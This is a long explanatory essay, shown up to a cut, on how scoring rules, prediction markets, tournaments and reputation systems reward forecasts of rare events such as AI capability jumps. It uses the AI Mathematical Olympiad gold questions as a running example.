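# Incentives for forecasting rare technological events: money, reputation and scoring rules

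## How forecasts are rewarded, and why rare technological events are a hard case

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that states how likely someone thinks an event is. Weather services publish such forecasts daily, bookmakers' odds imply them, and several websites now collect them on wars, elections, epidemics and technology. Good forecasting takes effort, so people who want forecasts have to offer something in return: trading profits, prize money, a place on a public leaderboard, or payment for guessing what other skilled forecasters will say. Most of the evidence on how well these rewards work comes from sports, elections and short-term geopolitics, where many questions are settled quickly. The rewards may not work as well for forecasting a sudden advance in artificial intelligence (AI), which may happen once, years from now, in a form that is hard to describe beforehand.

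### Questions, answers and track records

Nobody can score a forecast until someone has ruled on whether the event happened. This ruling is called the question's resolution, and whoever writes the question sets the criteria for it in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting site, likens these criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous (if nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed). Forecasters receive no score for Ambiguous or Annulled questions.

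At Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, a staff member decides how a contract resolves, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Careful wording can still leave ambiguous cases. One contract depended on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a leader who misses a key meeting because he is stuck in an elevator.

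The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind have happened in the past. If it has rained on three days in ten, the base rate of rain is 30%. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated in the long run, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore describes the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible (concentrated on few outcomes) while staying calibrated. Calibration also takes a long time to check when the probabilities are low. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent events, there is more than a one-in-three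 chance that none of them will happen.

### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most familiar one comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by issuing the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed.

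The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. On the modern scale, the ten rain forecasts in Brier's worked example average about 0.095. Forecasting the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

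A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from reporting one's true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting honestly.

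One sensible-looking rule that fails this test scores a forecast by its distance from the outcome, without squaring it. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q. When p is below one half, the error rises with q, so the best report is 0%; when p is above one half, the best report is 100%. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives this as its opening example of an improper rule. Someone who believes 10% expects an error of 0.18 from reporting 10% and 0.10 from reporting 0%. The rule is useless for rare events, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 40% both do best by reporting 0%.

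Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die. If a site scored people by the probability they gave to the correct answer, someone forecasting whether a roll will be a six would score higher on average by saying 5% than by saying 17%, even though 17% is right.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. This rule is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, almost the same, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If the event doesn't happen, the gap between them is tiny under either rule. A forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. *Who has the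 best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this forecaster to a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome. Metaculus, whose scores all derive from the log score, avoids infinite scores by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Properness also depends on how the score turns into money. A bonus proportional to a proper score keeps the incentive to be honest, as MacKay notes, but a bonus for passing a threshold generally destroys it.

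### Four ways to reward a forecaster

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens. A trader who believes the chance is 40% and sees a price of 30 cents expects to gain ten cents per contract, and buying pushes the price up. Traders who think the price is too high push it down by betting on No. The resulting price can be read as a probability, and traders' profits and losses serve as their scores. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money that works mainly as a measure of reputation.

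A prediction poll asks people directly for their probabilities, scores them, and combines them by formula. Metaculus, for example, publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It rewards forecasters with reputation by keeping a public track record for each of them. One of its measures, the Peer score, is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so one person can gain only if others lose. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, which gives people a reason to forecast early and keep their forecasts up to date.

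Tournaments rank entrants on a fixed set of questions and usually award prizes. The organiser has to decide how steeply the prize money rises with performance, and winner-takes-all is the steepest option. Metaculus adds up each entrant's Peer scores across the tournament, squares the total, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Entrants with a negative total get nothing.

Peer prediction does without the outcome. The organiser pays each person according to how their answer relates to other people's answers, so the money can arrive within days even if the question won't resolve for thirty years. In one form, reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn their reward by predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. (The Peer score on Metaculus is something else despite its name, since it needs a resolved question.)

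### A match, an election and a capability jump

A capability jump occurs when an AI system reaches a level of performance much earlier than past trends or most forecasters suggested. Forecasts of such jumps are hard to reward under any scheme that has to wait for an outcome.

| | Football match | National election | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable past cases | Thousands | Dozens | Few, and people dispute which count |
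| Odds | Often fairly even | Often close to even | Usually far from even |
| Time until the answer | Hours or days | Months, with a known date | Months to decades, with no known date |
| Clarity of resolution | A final score | An official count, seldom in dispute | Depends on the wording |
| Holders of private information | Many people, each knowing a little | Campaigns, pollsters, party insiders | A handful of staff at a few companies |

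Even in football, it is hard to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. MacKay describes a tournament that the mathematics department at York ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. Past results gave each side a 38% chance of winning, with a 24% chance of a draw, so nearly every match gave the organisers some evidence about who was forecasting well. MacKay won by 0.002 in average Brier score, but by the article's rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before anyone can be nearly certain that the result reflects skill. Since 64 matches in a month weren't enough to separate the leaders, a reputation based on three or four capability jumps in a decade won't show who is more skilled either.

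Long odds make it harder to tell careful forecasters from careless ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 US presidential election, as it looked from 2023, as an example of a 50/50 event. A forecaster who leans confidently one way on such an event gains or loses a lot. Most questions about capability jumps resolve No, and a careless forecaster can look good on those. Metaculus also publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat 50% and gives a perfect forecast 100 points. By its formula, a 5% forecast for something that then doesn't happen earns 93 points, whether it came from a month of research or a guess.

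Forecasts are also harder to score when an event has no set date. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. If the site scored only the days before resolution, people could gain by forecasting close to 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later, because a question that ends early can only resolve Yes. Metaculus prevents this by giving a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. But no scoring formula can prevent events from making a question's criteria unusable. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of criteria that depend on the reporting of a media outlet which then ceases to exist. Such problems become more likely the longer a question runs.

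Thousands of people know something about a football team's injuries or a candidate's prospects, and a market or a poll can combine what they know. But the private information that matters for forecasting a capability jump may be held by only a few people. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came out of an effort that three people began a few months earlier.

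The sums at stake also differ. Bets on the 2026 World Cup final totaled $5.7 billion across Kalshi and Polymarket, according to a Fortune headline. Polymarket's contract on whether an AI would win math Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 drew about $1 million from 929 traders (Struct, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*).

### Improbable events and new events

People call an event "rare" either because it is improbable or because it is new, and a forecaster needs different things in each case.

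A large earthquake in a given city next week is improbable. MacKay uses the earthquake forecaster as an example of someone whose correct answer might usually be below one in a million. But because earthquakes are an old phenomenon, seismologists can count past ones, agree roughly on a base rate, and argue about whether this week differs from the average. A funder can also pool such questions across enough cities and years that some of the earthquakes happen.

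An event that has never happened has no agreed base rate, but it need not be improbable. One example is an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, held since 1959, with six hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. In February 2022, when the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their predictions about it, no machine had come close. A forecaster could have counted the past Olympiads, none of which had a machine medallist, looked at how quickly programs went from respectable to unbeatable at chess and Go, or extended the trend on easier mathematics tests. Each method gives a different starting number, and the theory of scoring rules gives no basis for choosing between them. Brier advised forecasters without skill to state the climatological probability, meaning the long-run frequency from weather records, but AI gold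 had no such frequency. For the same reason, there was no obvious benchmark for judging whether a given forecast showed any skill.

Newness also makes resolution harder, because the people who write the criteria have to guess what the event will look like. Several platforms asked about Olympiad gold, and they did not ask the same thing:

- Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a one-sentence rule and named two outside verifiers, the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge (a proposed contest for AI systems) and the trading firm XTX Markets.
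- Polymarket's contract named the Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, and was to pay if either showed that an AI had won.
- A Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required the AI to keep to the human time limits and the result to appear in reliable publications within a month, but allowed proofs in ordinary or formal language.
- Another, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had done it.

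Traders on that last question argued over whether a newer model tested on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano said that only the 2025 contest mattered. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI's code be public before the first day of the contest. He argued that such a condition can stop a claim from being judged true even when the technical capability exists.

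In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, within the 4.5-hour limit for each sitting. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the standard they apply to students, but did not check the system behind them. OpenAI reported the same score. Yet in the last trades that Struct lists for the Polymarket contract, a No share cost 99.9 cents. Traders had evidently concluded that the contract's named sources would not certify a gold-medal score. Someone who had correctly predicted the achievement and bought Yes stood to lose the whole stake.

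The medal also may not have measured what people cared about. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. On that reading, whether the question resolved Yes or No depended a good deal on which six problems the organisers happened to choose.

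In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu became the first AI model to earn full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports a perfect score for a Huawei system as well. Anyone forecasting AI gold at the 2027 Olympiad can therefore start from two years of results. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no such record in 2022, and neither does anyone now forecasting a capability that no system has yet shown.

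## The case for prediction markets with real money

The main argument for real-money markets is that they spare the sponsor from having to pick out the good forecasters, which is hard when nobody has a track record on the question. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) argues that traders select themselves. They bet on the subjects where they think they know most, and those who overrate themselves lose money. They can also profit by correcting other people's biases, so the sponsor doesn't have to correct them.

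Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues (2008), a group of 22 scholars, made a similar case in *The Promise of Prediction Markets* and urged the US government to loosen its restrictions. They wrote that almost anyone can take part in a market, and that the chance of profit or loss gives people a strong reason to look for better information. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) point out in *Prediction Markets* that a price can be efficient even if some traders are irrational, as long as rational traders are behind the marginal trade, though they doubt that real prediction markets are literally efficient. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) write in *Prediction Markets* that people probably also stake more on the predictions they feel surest of, so the price gives confident opinions more weight. Traders who keep losing eventually run out of money and leave.

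Early prediction markets had a good record. In the last week before the US presidential elections of 1988 to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, missed the main parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, while Gallup's final polls missed by 2.1. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. But in a small sample, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found no meaningful difference between markets in economic statistics and the average forecast of about 50 professionals.

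### How a profit corrects a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system passes some difficult test by the end of the year, and it trades at 5 cents. A trader studies the test for a week and concludes that the chance is 15%, so she expects to gain 10 cents on each contract she buys at that price. She buys everything on offer at 5 cents, then at 6 cents, and so on until the price reaches her estimate of 15 cents, where another contract would gain her nothing on average. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have kept buying, so traders who disagree more with the price bet more.

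A trader who thinks a contract priced at 5 cents is worth 15 cents can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. If she is right, the people who sold to her at 5 cents lose an average of 10 cents per contract. If the old price was right, she can expect to lose money on the contracts she bought above it. Over many such bets, traders who make prices more accurate win money from those who make them less accurate, and so have more to bet with.

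Prices can respond quickly to news. In summer 2003, the betting exchange TradeSports listed a contract on whether John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would be out of his job by the end of August. Early prices implied a chance of about 40%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that this rose to around 80% within minutes of the first reports citing Pentagon insiders, hours before the news was widely known.

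But the trader's reward also depends on how many contracts other people will sell her. If 1,000 are on offer, spread evenly between 5 and 15 cents, she pays 10 cents on average and expects to make $50, which is poor pay for a week's research. With 100,000 on offer at the same prices, she would expect to make $5,000.

Hanson gives two reasons why a trader may find nobody to trade with. The first is the thin market problem. If only one person has useful information and everyone else knows they have none, nobody will trade with that person and the price won't reflect the information. The second is that trading is irrational for most people. One trader's gain is another's loss, so anyone offered a trade should wonder what the other party knows. Economists call the formal version of this argument the no-trade theorem. People trade in real markets anyway because they enjoy betting, want to show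 off, or are mistaken about how much they know. Hanson doubts that new markets can attract much more of this betting without taking it from existing ones.

Plenty of people bet on football for fun, but probably far fewer would bet on a question about a technical benchmark three years from now. The best-informed people may also all work at the same few companies, which would bring the market close to Hanson's worst case.

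### A sponsor who takes the other side

Hanson proposes that whoever wants the forecast should pay for the losing side of the bets. Some critics say a market needs gamblers or hedgers because informed traders alone can't sustain it. In Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, Hanson replies that this is true only if the sponsor wants the answer for free.

The sponsor pays through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and always trades at it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, builds one out of the log score. The program displays a current probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. In return they agree to pay the log score of the old number and receive the log score of the new one. Someone who moves the probability from r to s therefore gets

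b ln(s) − b ln(r) if the event happens, and

b ln(1 − s) − b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't.

The sponsor sets the size of the stakes by choosing an amount of money, b. A trader has no control over the current probability, r, so the best new probability, s, is the one that maximises the expected log score, which is the trader's honest belief. Anyone who disagrees with the current probability expects to profit from changing it, even if nobody else ever trades. The system therefore works as a scoring rule with one participant and as a market with many.

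Traders on such a market don't have to think about logarithms. They buy contracts, and the program works out the charge from a cost function. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the version for a single yes-or-no contract:

C(q) = b ln(e^((q + a)/b) + 1)

Here q is the number of Yes contracts that traders hold, and a sets the opening price. A trader who changes the total from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price at any moment is the slope of this function:

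p = e^((q + a)/b) / (e^((q + a)/b) + 1)

To open at a probability p₀, the sponsor sets a to b ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

The cost function and the log score lead to the same payments. At price p, e^((q + a)/b) equals p/(1 − p), so C equals b ln(1/(1 − p)). A trader who raises the price from r to s therefore pays b ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)) and receives b ln(s/(1 − s)) − b ln(r/(1 − r)) contracts, each worth $1 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the trader loses the amount paid, which equals the fall in the log score. If it does, subtracting the cost from the payout leaves b ln(s/r), which equals the rise in the log score.

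Suppose a sponsor opens a market at 2% with b set to $1,000. One trader moves the price to 10%, and another then moves it to 60%, where it stays.

| | Price move | Contracts | Money paid in | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 2% to 10% | 1,695 | $85 | gains $1,609 | loses $85 |
| Second trader | 10% to 60% | 2,603 | $811 | gains $1,792 | loses $811 |
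| Sponsor | 2% to 60% | 4,297 sold | $896 received | loses $3,401 | gains $896 |

Each trader pays off the one before, so the intermediate prices cancel out when the sponsor adds up the bill. If the event happens after the price has reached p, the sponsor owes b ln(p) − b ln(p₀), or b ln(p/p₀), regardless of how many people traded. This is largest when traders have pushed the price all the way to 100%, which gives a worst-case loss of

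b ln(1/p₀).

In the example, that is $1,000 × ln(50), or $3,912. If the event doesn't happen, the sponsor can lose at most b ln(1/(1 − p₀)), or $20. So the first formula gives the sponsor's maximum loss whenever the market opens below 50%.

The sponsor's worst-case loss grows slowly as the opening price falls. With the same b, it is $693 for a market that opens at 50% and $6,908 for one that opens at 0.1%. The expected loss falls with the opening price. Hanson shows that a sponsor who opens at their honest belief can expect to lose at most b times the entropy of that belief, which for a yes-or-no event is p₀ ln(1/p₀) + (1 − p₀) ln(1/(1 − p₀)). That comes to $693 at 50% but only $98 at 2%. The sponsor's loss is also the traders' income. The sponsor of the 2% market has to keep $3,912 in reserve, but judging by the opening odds, traders who found out the answer for certain could expect to share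 only $98.

A sponsor can increase the reward by raising b, but if b is too large, even heavy trading barely moves the price, and if it is too small, a few trades swing the price wildly. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call the choice "more art than science". Other cost functions are possible. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, prove that for a given worst-case loss no design absorbs trades better at every price. Some do better near even odds. Others do better near 0% and 100%, so someone running a market on long shots might prefer one of those.

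The guarantee of honesty also depends on the trader being risk-neutral and trading only once. Someone who can trade again later may do better by bluffing, that is, pushing the price the wrong way, waiting for others to follow, and then profiting from the correction. Bluffing seems a bigger worry when a few insiders hold most of the information, because other traders will infer a lot from each of their trades.

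Companies including Yahoo and Microsoft had adopted the logarithmic rule by 2010, according to Chen and Pennock. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes the rule's use in markets where traders bet on which AI model will win a competition. Members of the public fund the subsidy for these markets and earn trading fees in return for taking on the bounded loss.

The largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, use order books, which match traders' offers with one another. They don't use automated market makers, which were supposed to help with questions few people want to bet on. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* An automated market maker needs money up front for every question, which is impractical across thousands of markets, and its operator can't adjust the cost function once trading has begun. US derivatives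 rules also assume order books. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later dropped it.

### Accurate forecasters can still lose money

The switch to order books also weakens the link between accuracy and profit. Under Hanson's rule a trader's profit is the improvement in the log score, so the more accurate forecaster must earn more over time. In an order book the trader also has to decide how much to bet, and a good forecaster can bet too much or too little.

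Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes. Market prices imply probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecaster gives 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster is badly wrong but has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market. If she sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, a popular rule that treats the bettor's own probabilities as correct, she loses 28 cents per dollar staked on average.

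A forecaster can also have a worse Brier score than the market and still profit by trading against it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 trades at 2 cents, the true chance of the event is 5%, and a forecaster says 30%. His expected Brier score is much worse than the market's, but if he buys, he makes 3 cents per contract on average. A small trade on a single yes-or-no question is profitable on average if it is in the right direction, so his exaggerated forecast earns as much per contract as a careful estimate would.

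The paper's main result is a rule for sizing bets so that greater accuracy leads to an expected profit, provided there are enough offers on the other side. For someone judged by the Brier score, the bet should be proportional to the gap between forecast and price. The expected profit then has three parts:

profit = improvement in score + divergence − liquidity loss

Divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. Liquidity loss is the extra amount a trader pays because buying pushes the price up. In the worked example above, the first trader paid $85 for 1,695 contracts that would have cost $34 at a fixed price of 2 cents, so her liquidity loss was $51. By the log version of the formula, the divergence between 10% and 2% is also worth $51. Gu and colleagues prove that these two parts always cancel under an automated market maker, leaving only the improvement in score. In an order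 book they needn't cancel, so a trader can profit from divergence alone.

A simulation tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models had made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket, assuming that trades don't move prices. Most models lost money, but with bets sized by the Brier version of the rule, the best model, a variant of Gemini 3.1 Pro, returned 39% and Claude Fable 5 returned 29%. One variant of GPT-5.5 returned 17% even though it was less accurate than the market.

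Gu and colleagues also gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. It finished with $361, a return of 80%, but the return was 24% without its three best and three worst trades. They present this as a test of whether the method works with real fees and prices, and it can't support much more than that. One of them works for Kalshi, and the agent avoided contracts with ambiguous resolution criteria, which would rule out many questions about new technology.

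This qualifies the claim that markets reward informed traders and drive out uninformed ones. The claim may hold for someone who makes hundreds of well-sized bets, but it is much weaker for someone who bets on one capability jump, because the profit then depends mostly on being on the right side of the price.

### Does real money buy accuracy?

Even if profits reward the right people, a play-money market might forecast just as well, and it is cheaper to run and raises fewer legal problems. It could even be more accurate, because in a real-money market rich people can move prices whether or not they know anything. On a play-money site, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note, traders can get rich only by predicting well.

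A study compared real-money and play-money prediction markets on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. TradeSports used real money, with an average of $7,530 in trades per contract. NewsFutures used play money, which its richest players could spend at monthly auctions on prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For each game, the study used the last price before noon on the day of the game.

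The two sites performed almost identically, with an average log score of −0.631 on each. When the researchers entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human entrants, the play-money market ranked 11th after 14 weeks and the real-money market 12th. The lead author ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the outcome, but it is hard to see how that could have affected scores calculated from public prices and football results.

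Football hardly tests what real money is meant to do. Newspapers and television had already analysed every team, and large betting markets existed elsewhere. Prices on the two sites differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, so neither had much room to beat the other. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues say that fans' interest in the sport and the existing betting markets had already produced most of the research. That left traders to weigh well-known information, and play money is a good enough incentive for that.

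A later study by Rosenbloom and Notz, summarised in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008), also found no significant difference between real-money and play-money markets for baseball, basketball and hockey. But real-money markets were significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day. They were also better on a small mixed set that included political events, tennis and golf. One explanation Rosenbloom and Notz offer is that everyone can look up bookmakers' odds on a big team game, whereas on other subjects people with superior knowledge go where they can make money from it. They also suggest that play-money sites keep losing traders who would go broke on a real-money site.

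Gruca and colleagues then compared the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets with the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game that grew to more than a million registered players, using 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. The average percentage error, on a measure that treats high and low forecasts alike, was 41% for real money and 31% for play money. The difference in favour of play money just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

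The Iowa film markets were a weak version of a real-money market, though. Only people with a university affiliation could trade, so a studio employee with useful information couldn't act on it. In nine of the 19 markets, all the traders were business students who had to make at least two trades as coursework, using $5 or $10 that the organisers had given them. The study mostly shows that students trading with small sums they were given don't forecast better than a large crowd of film fans.

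One of the films shows how a market can miss an unlikely outcome. The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened in 2003, Iowa traders gave it an 87% chance of earning more than $60 million in four weeks. It earned $41 million. The contract for that result had been selling for about 3 cents, so anyone who expected the low total could have made more than thirty times their money. Evidently too few people expected it, or those who did weren't allowed to trade.

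Gruca and colleagues also checked whether good forecasters accumulate play money over time, making prices more accurate. Across 568 films from 1999 to 2002, prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange did not become significantly more accurate. They suspect that the many new players gave skilled traders people to profit from but also made prices harder to correct.

*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) is the best-controlled comparison. Earlier studies had compared different websites with different users and slightly different contracts, but this one used 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, which ran both kinds of market on one platform. Across all events, play money was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. However, the two kinds of market didn't cover the same set of events, and on identical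 events real money was significantly more accurate. The large number of observations overstates the strength of the evidence, because all the trades in one contract share a single outcome.

None of these studies covers an event as new or as distant as a capability jump. Football is the least similar, because the relevant information was public and past results gave a good idea of the odds. Films are a little closer because each one is new, but forecasters can compare it with hundreds of earlier films and learn the result within weeks. The political events in the Rosenbloom and Notz sample and the varied contracts on iPredict probably come closest, and in both cases real-money markets did better when the comparison was fair. That fits the theory that money matters most when useful information is scarce and someone has to find it. Still, this is modest evidence to apply to questions that take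 years to resolve.

### Markets on science and technology

A few markets have dealt with technology directly. One was the Foresight Exchange, a play-money site that specialised in long-term scientific questions. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues cite research by Pennock and others which found that its prices closely tracked how often events happened. This is encouraging evidence of calibration, but it doesn't show whether real money would have done better on the same questions. A site can also be well calibrated overall without being good at spotting sudden advances.

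Siemens set up an internal real-money market on whether it would finish a software project on time. Traders were certain that it would not, while the company's planning tools still suggested that it could. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the Siemens and Hewlett-Packard markets had only about 20 to 60 traders each, and that both companies had to subsidise them by giving people a starting portfolio or matching their deposits. Even so, getting employees to trade was a major challenge.

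Siemens's market is probably the most similar of these cases to a market on AI capabilities, because a small technical staff had the useful knowledge. But Siemens could invite that staff to trade. An outside funder forecasting what an AI company will achieve next year would need the company's employees to bet on their own unreleased work, which their employer or insider trading rules may well forbid.

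## The case for public scores and reputation

Prediction polls avoid the thin market problem because forecasters don't need anyone to bet against. The best-known advocates of polls are Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania. They led the Good Judgment Project, which won the forecasting tournaments held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They argue that people will work hard for a good score and a place among the best, even if accuracy earns them no money. A poll also records what each person forecast and when, so the sponsor can give more weight to those who have been right before.

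Markets also give more weight to people who have been right, but a poll's records contain other signs of skill. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that how often people updated their forecasts was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy. Pavel Atanasov, who led the project's comparison of polls with markets, points out in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a market can't use this information until skilled forecasters have won money. Paal adds in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that forecasters could discuss questions in a comments section, so some of their reasoning was also recorded.

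The volunteers' pay was modest and didn't depend on accuracy. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), new recruits completed about two hours of tests and an hour of training. Anyone who then made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first season and $250 in later ones. The 50 most accurate forecasters appeared on a leaderboard, and the top 2% could join the superforecasters the next season. The average superforecaster answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each, which is a lot of work for such modest pay. But the markets and polls all had leaderboards, so it is hard to tell how much of this effort came from wanting to rank well and how much from enjoying the questions.

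### Scoring a forecast that stays open for months

A sponsor usually wants a good forecast on every day a question is open, so in the Good Judgment Project's polls, a forecaster's score on a question was the average of their daily Brier scores. If they didn't log in, the site carried their last forecast forward. For days before their first forecast, and for questions they skipped, they received the average score of the other forecasters in their group. This meant that nobody could climb the leaderboard by answering only easy questions, and anyone who expected to beat the group had a reason to start early.

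Metaculus averages a forecaster's scores over the time a question is open. Its example uses the Baseline score, on which a forecast of 50% earns zero. A question stays open for five days and resolves Yes. One forecaster misses the first day, forecasts 40% on the second, raises it to 70% on the third, leaves it there on the fourth and raises it to 80% on the fifth. Her daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

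The drawback is that people have to keep checking their forecasts. Metaculus concedes that someone with excellent judgment can score badly just because they had no time to update. It has considered instead scoring only the forecast each person has standing at the end of the "hidden period". This is the first few days of a question, when the site hides the crowd's median so that people can't copy it.

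Averaging daily scores can also make a bad forecaster look good. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) argues this about models of the 2024 US elections. Suppose a model overreacts to every good poll for a candidate, jumping to 80% and then predictably falling back to 60%. If the candidate wins, the days at 80% improve the model's average score, even though the jumps were mistakes. Over many independent questions, overreacting worsens the average score. But the daily scores for a single election all depend on one outcome, and the same is true of forecasts about a single capability jump.

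### Absolute and relative scores

An absolute score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, while a relative score compares the forecast with other people's. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) points out that if a site rewarded only absolute accuracy, people could collect points by answering 99.999% to questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Metaculus used to award points for both accuracy and the number of questions answered, and some questions gave forecasters points whatever the result. An Astral Codex Ten post compares two imaginary forecasters. Susan researches each question for an hour and is always right, while Randy spends ten seconds on each and goes with his gut, so he answers 360 questions for every one of hers. On the question used in the post, a perfect answer earned about 200 points and a lazy one about 50, so Randy would end up with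 around 90 times Susan's score.

Relative scores remove the free points, because one forecaster's gain is another's loss. They also give forecasters a reason to skip some questions. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, compares each person's Brier score with the community's average, and *Scoring Rules* notes that this encourages people to forecast only where they think they know more than the community. The choice of comparison also affects morale. Metaculus once compared each forecaster with the crowd's median, which beats most of its members, so most forecasters had negative scores and many found this demoralising. The Peer score that replaced it averages zero by construction.

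Luck can distort leaderboard rankings. When Metaculus ranked people by their average Peer score, the winners had all answered fewer than five questions. After it set a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had answered just over 30. It now gives anyone with fewer than 40 questions a score of zero on each missing one, so an average of +50 on four questions becomes +5 on forty. It also decided against medals for three- or six-month periods because they had too few questions for skill to show.

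The value of this standing is also unclear. The well-known blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who uses Metaculus, wrote in 2022 that nobody had ever asked for his score before deciding whether to trust him. He suggested that reputations would mean more if, say, Wall Street firms guaranteed interviews to people on the leaderboards. But he acknowledged that Metaculus worked and that many people on its leaderboard were excellent forecasters.

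### Play money as a reputation score

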